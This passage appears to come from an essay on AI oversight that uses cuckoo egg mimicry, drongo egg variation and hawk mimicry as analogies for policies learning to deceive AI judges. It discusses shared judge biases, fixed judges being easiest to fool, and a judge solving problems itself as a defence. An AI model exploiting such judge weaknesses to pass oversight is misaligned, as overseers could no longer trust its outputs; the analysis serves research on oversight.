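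Mimicry is good evidence that selection alone can produce deception that works across targets, and that shared biases are one way this happens. It is weaker evidence that such deception will often work on new overseers, because so many mimics depend on one receiver. Mimicry also can't show that optimizing against a neural network finds the same weaknesses as natural selection. It supports the general logic of premises 2 and 3, but researchers still have to find out which biases judges share.

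### Receivers that evolve in response

A host that accepts a cuckoo's egg may lose its whole brood, so selection favours hosts that are harder to fool, and different hosts can evolve different defences. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) studied three hosts of the cuckoo finch, an African bird that also lays in other birds' nests. The hosts used different visual cues to recognise foreign eggs, and the one whose own eggs varied most was the least precise at telling eggs apart.

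Variation can be a strong defence by itself. African cuckoos lay eggs that match the range of eggs laid by fork-tailed drongos almost perfectly, but each drongo's eggs have their own colour and pattern. *When perfection isn't enough* used a simulation to estimate that drongos would reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs. The estimate fell to 35.9% when the simulation gave all drongos identical eggs. Cuckoos can copy the range of drongo eggs, but a cuckoo can't know which nest its own egg will match. A judge that solves each problem first has a similar advantage, because it compares the answer with its own solution to that specific problem.

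Hosts have also adapted to the cuckoo's resemblance to a hawk. National Geographic's *Cuckoos mimic hawks to fool small birds* reports that reed warblers flee from stuffed hawks but attack stuffed cuckoos. Even so, *A parasite in wolf's clothing* found that hawk-like bars reduce these attacks. *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* (Attwood, Lund and colleagues, 2023) found that drongos, unlike reed warblers, attack hawks as well as cuckoos, so the disguise gives little protection even if it fools them.

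A deception can work better on new receivers than on those that have faced it for generations. Tits have had little reason to evolve a better response, because they lose only some time at the feeder to a false alarm. With AI judges, by contrast, the training overseer is usually the easiest to fool, because the policy keeps learning while the judge stays the same. A judge also loses nothing by accepting a wrong answer, so it improves only if someone notices the mistake and changes the judge.
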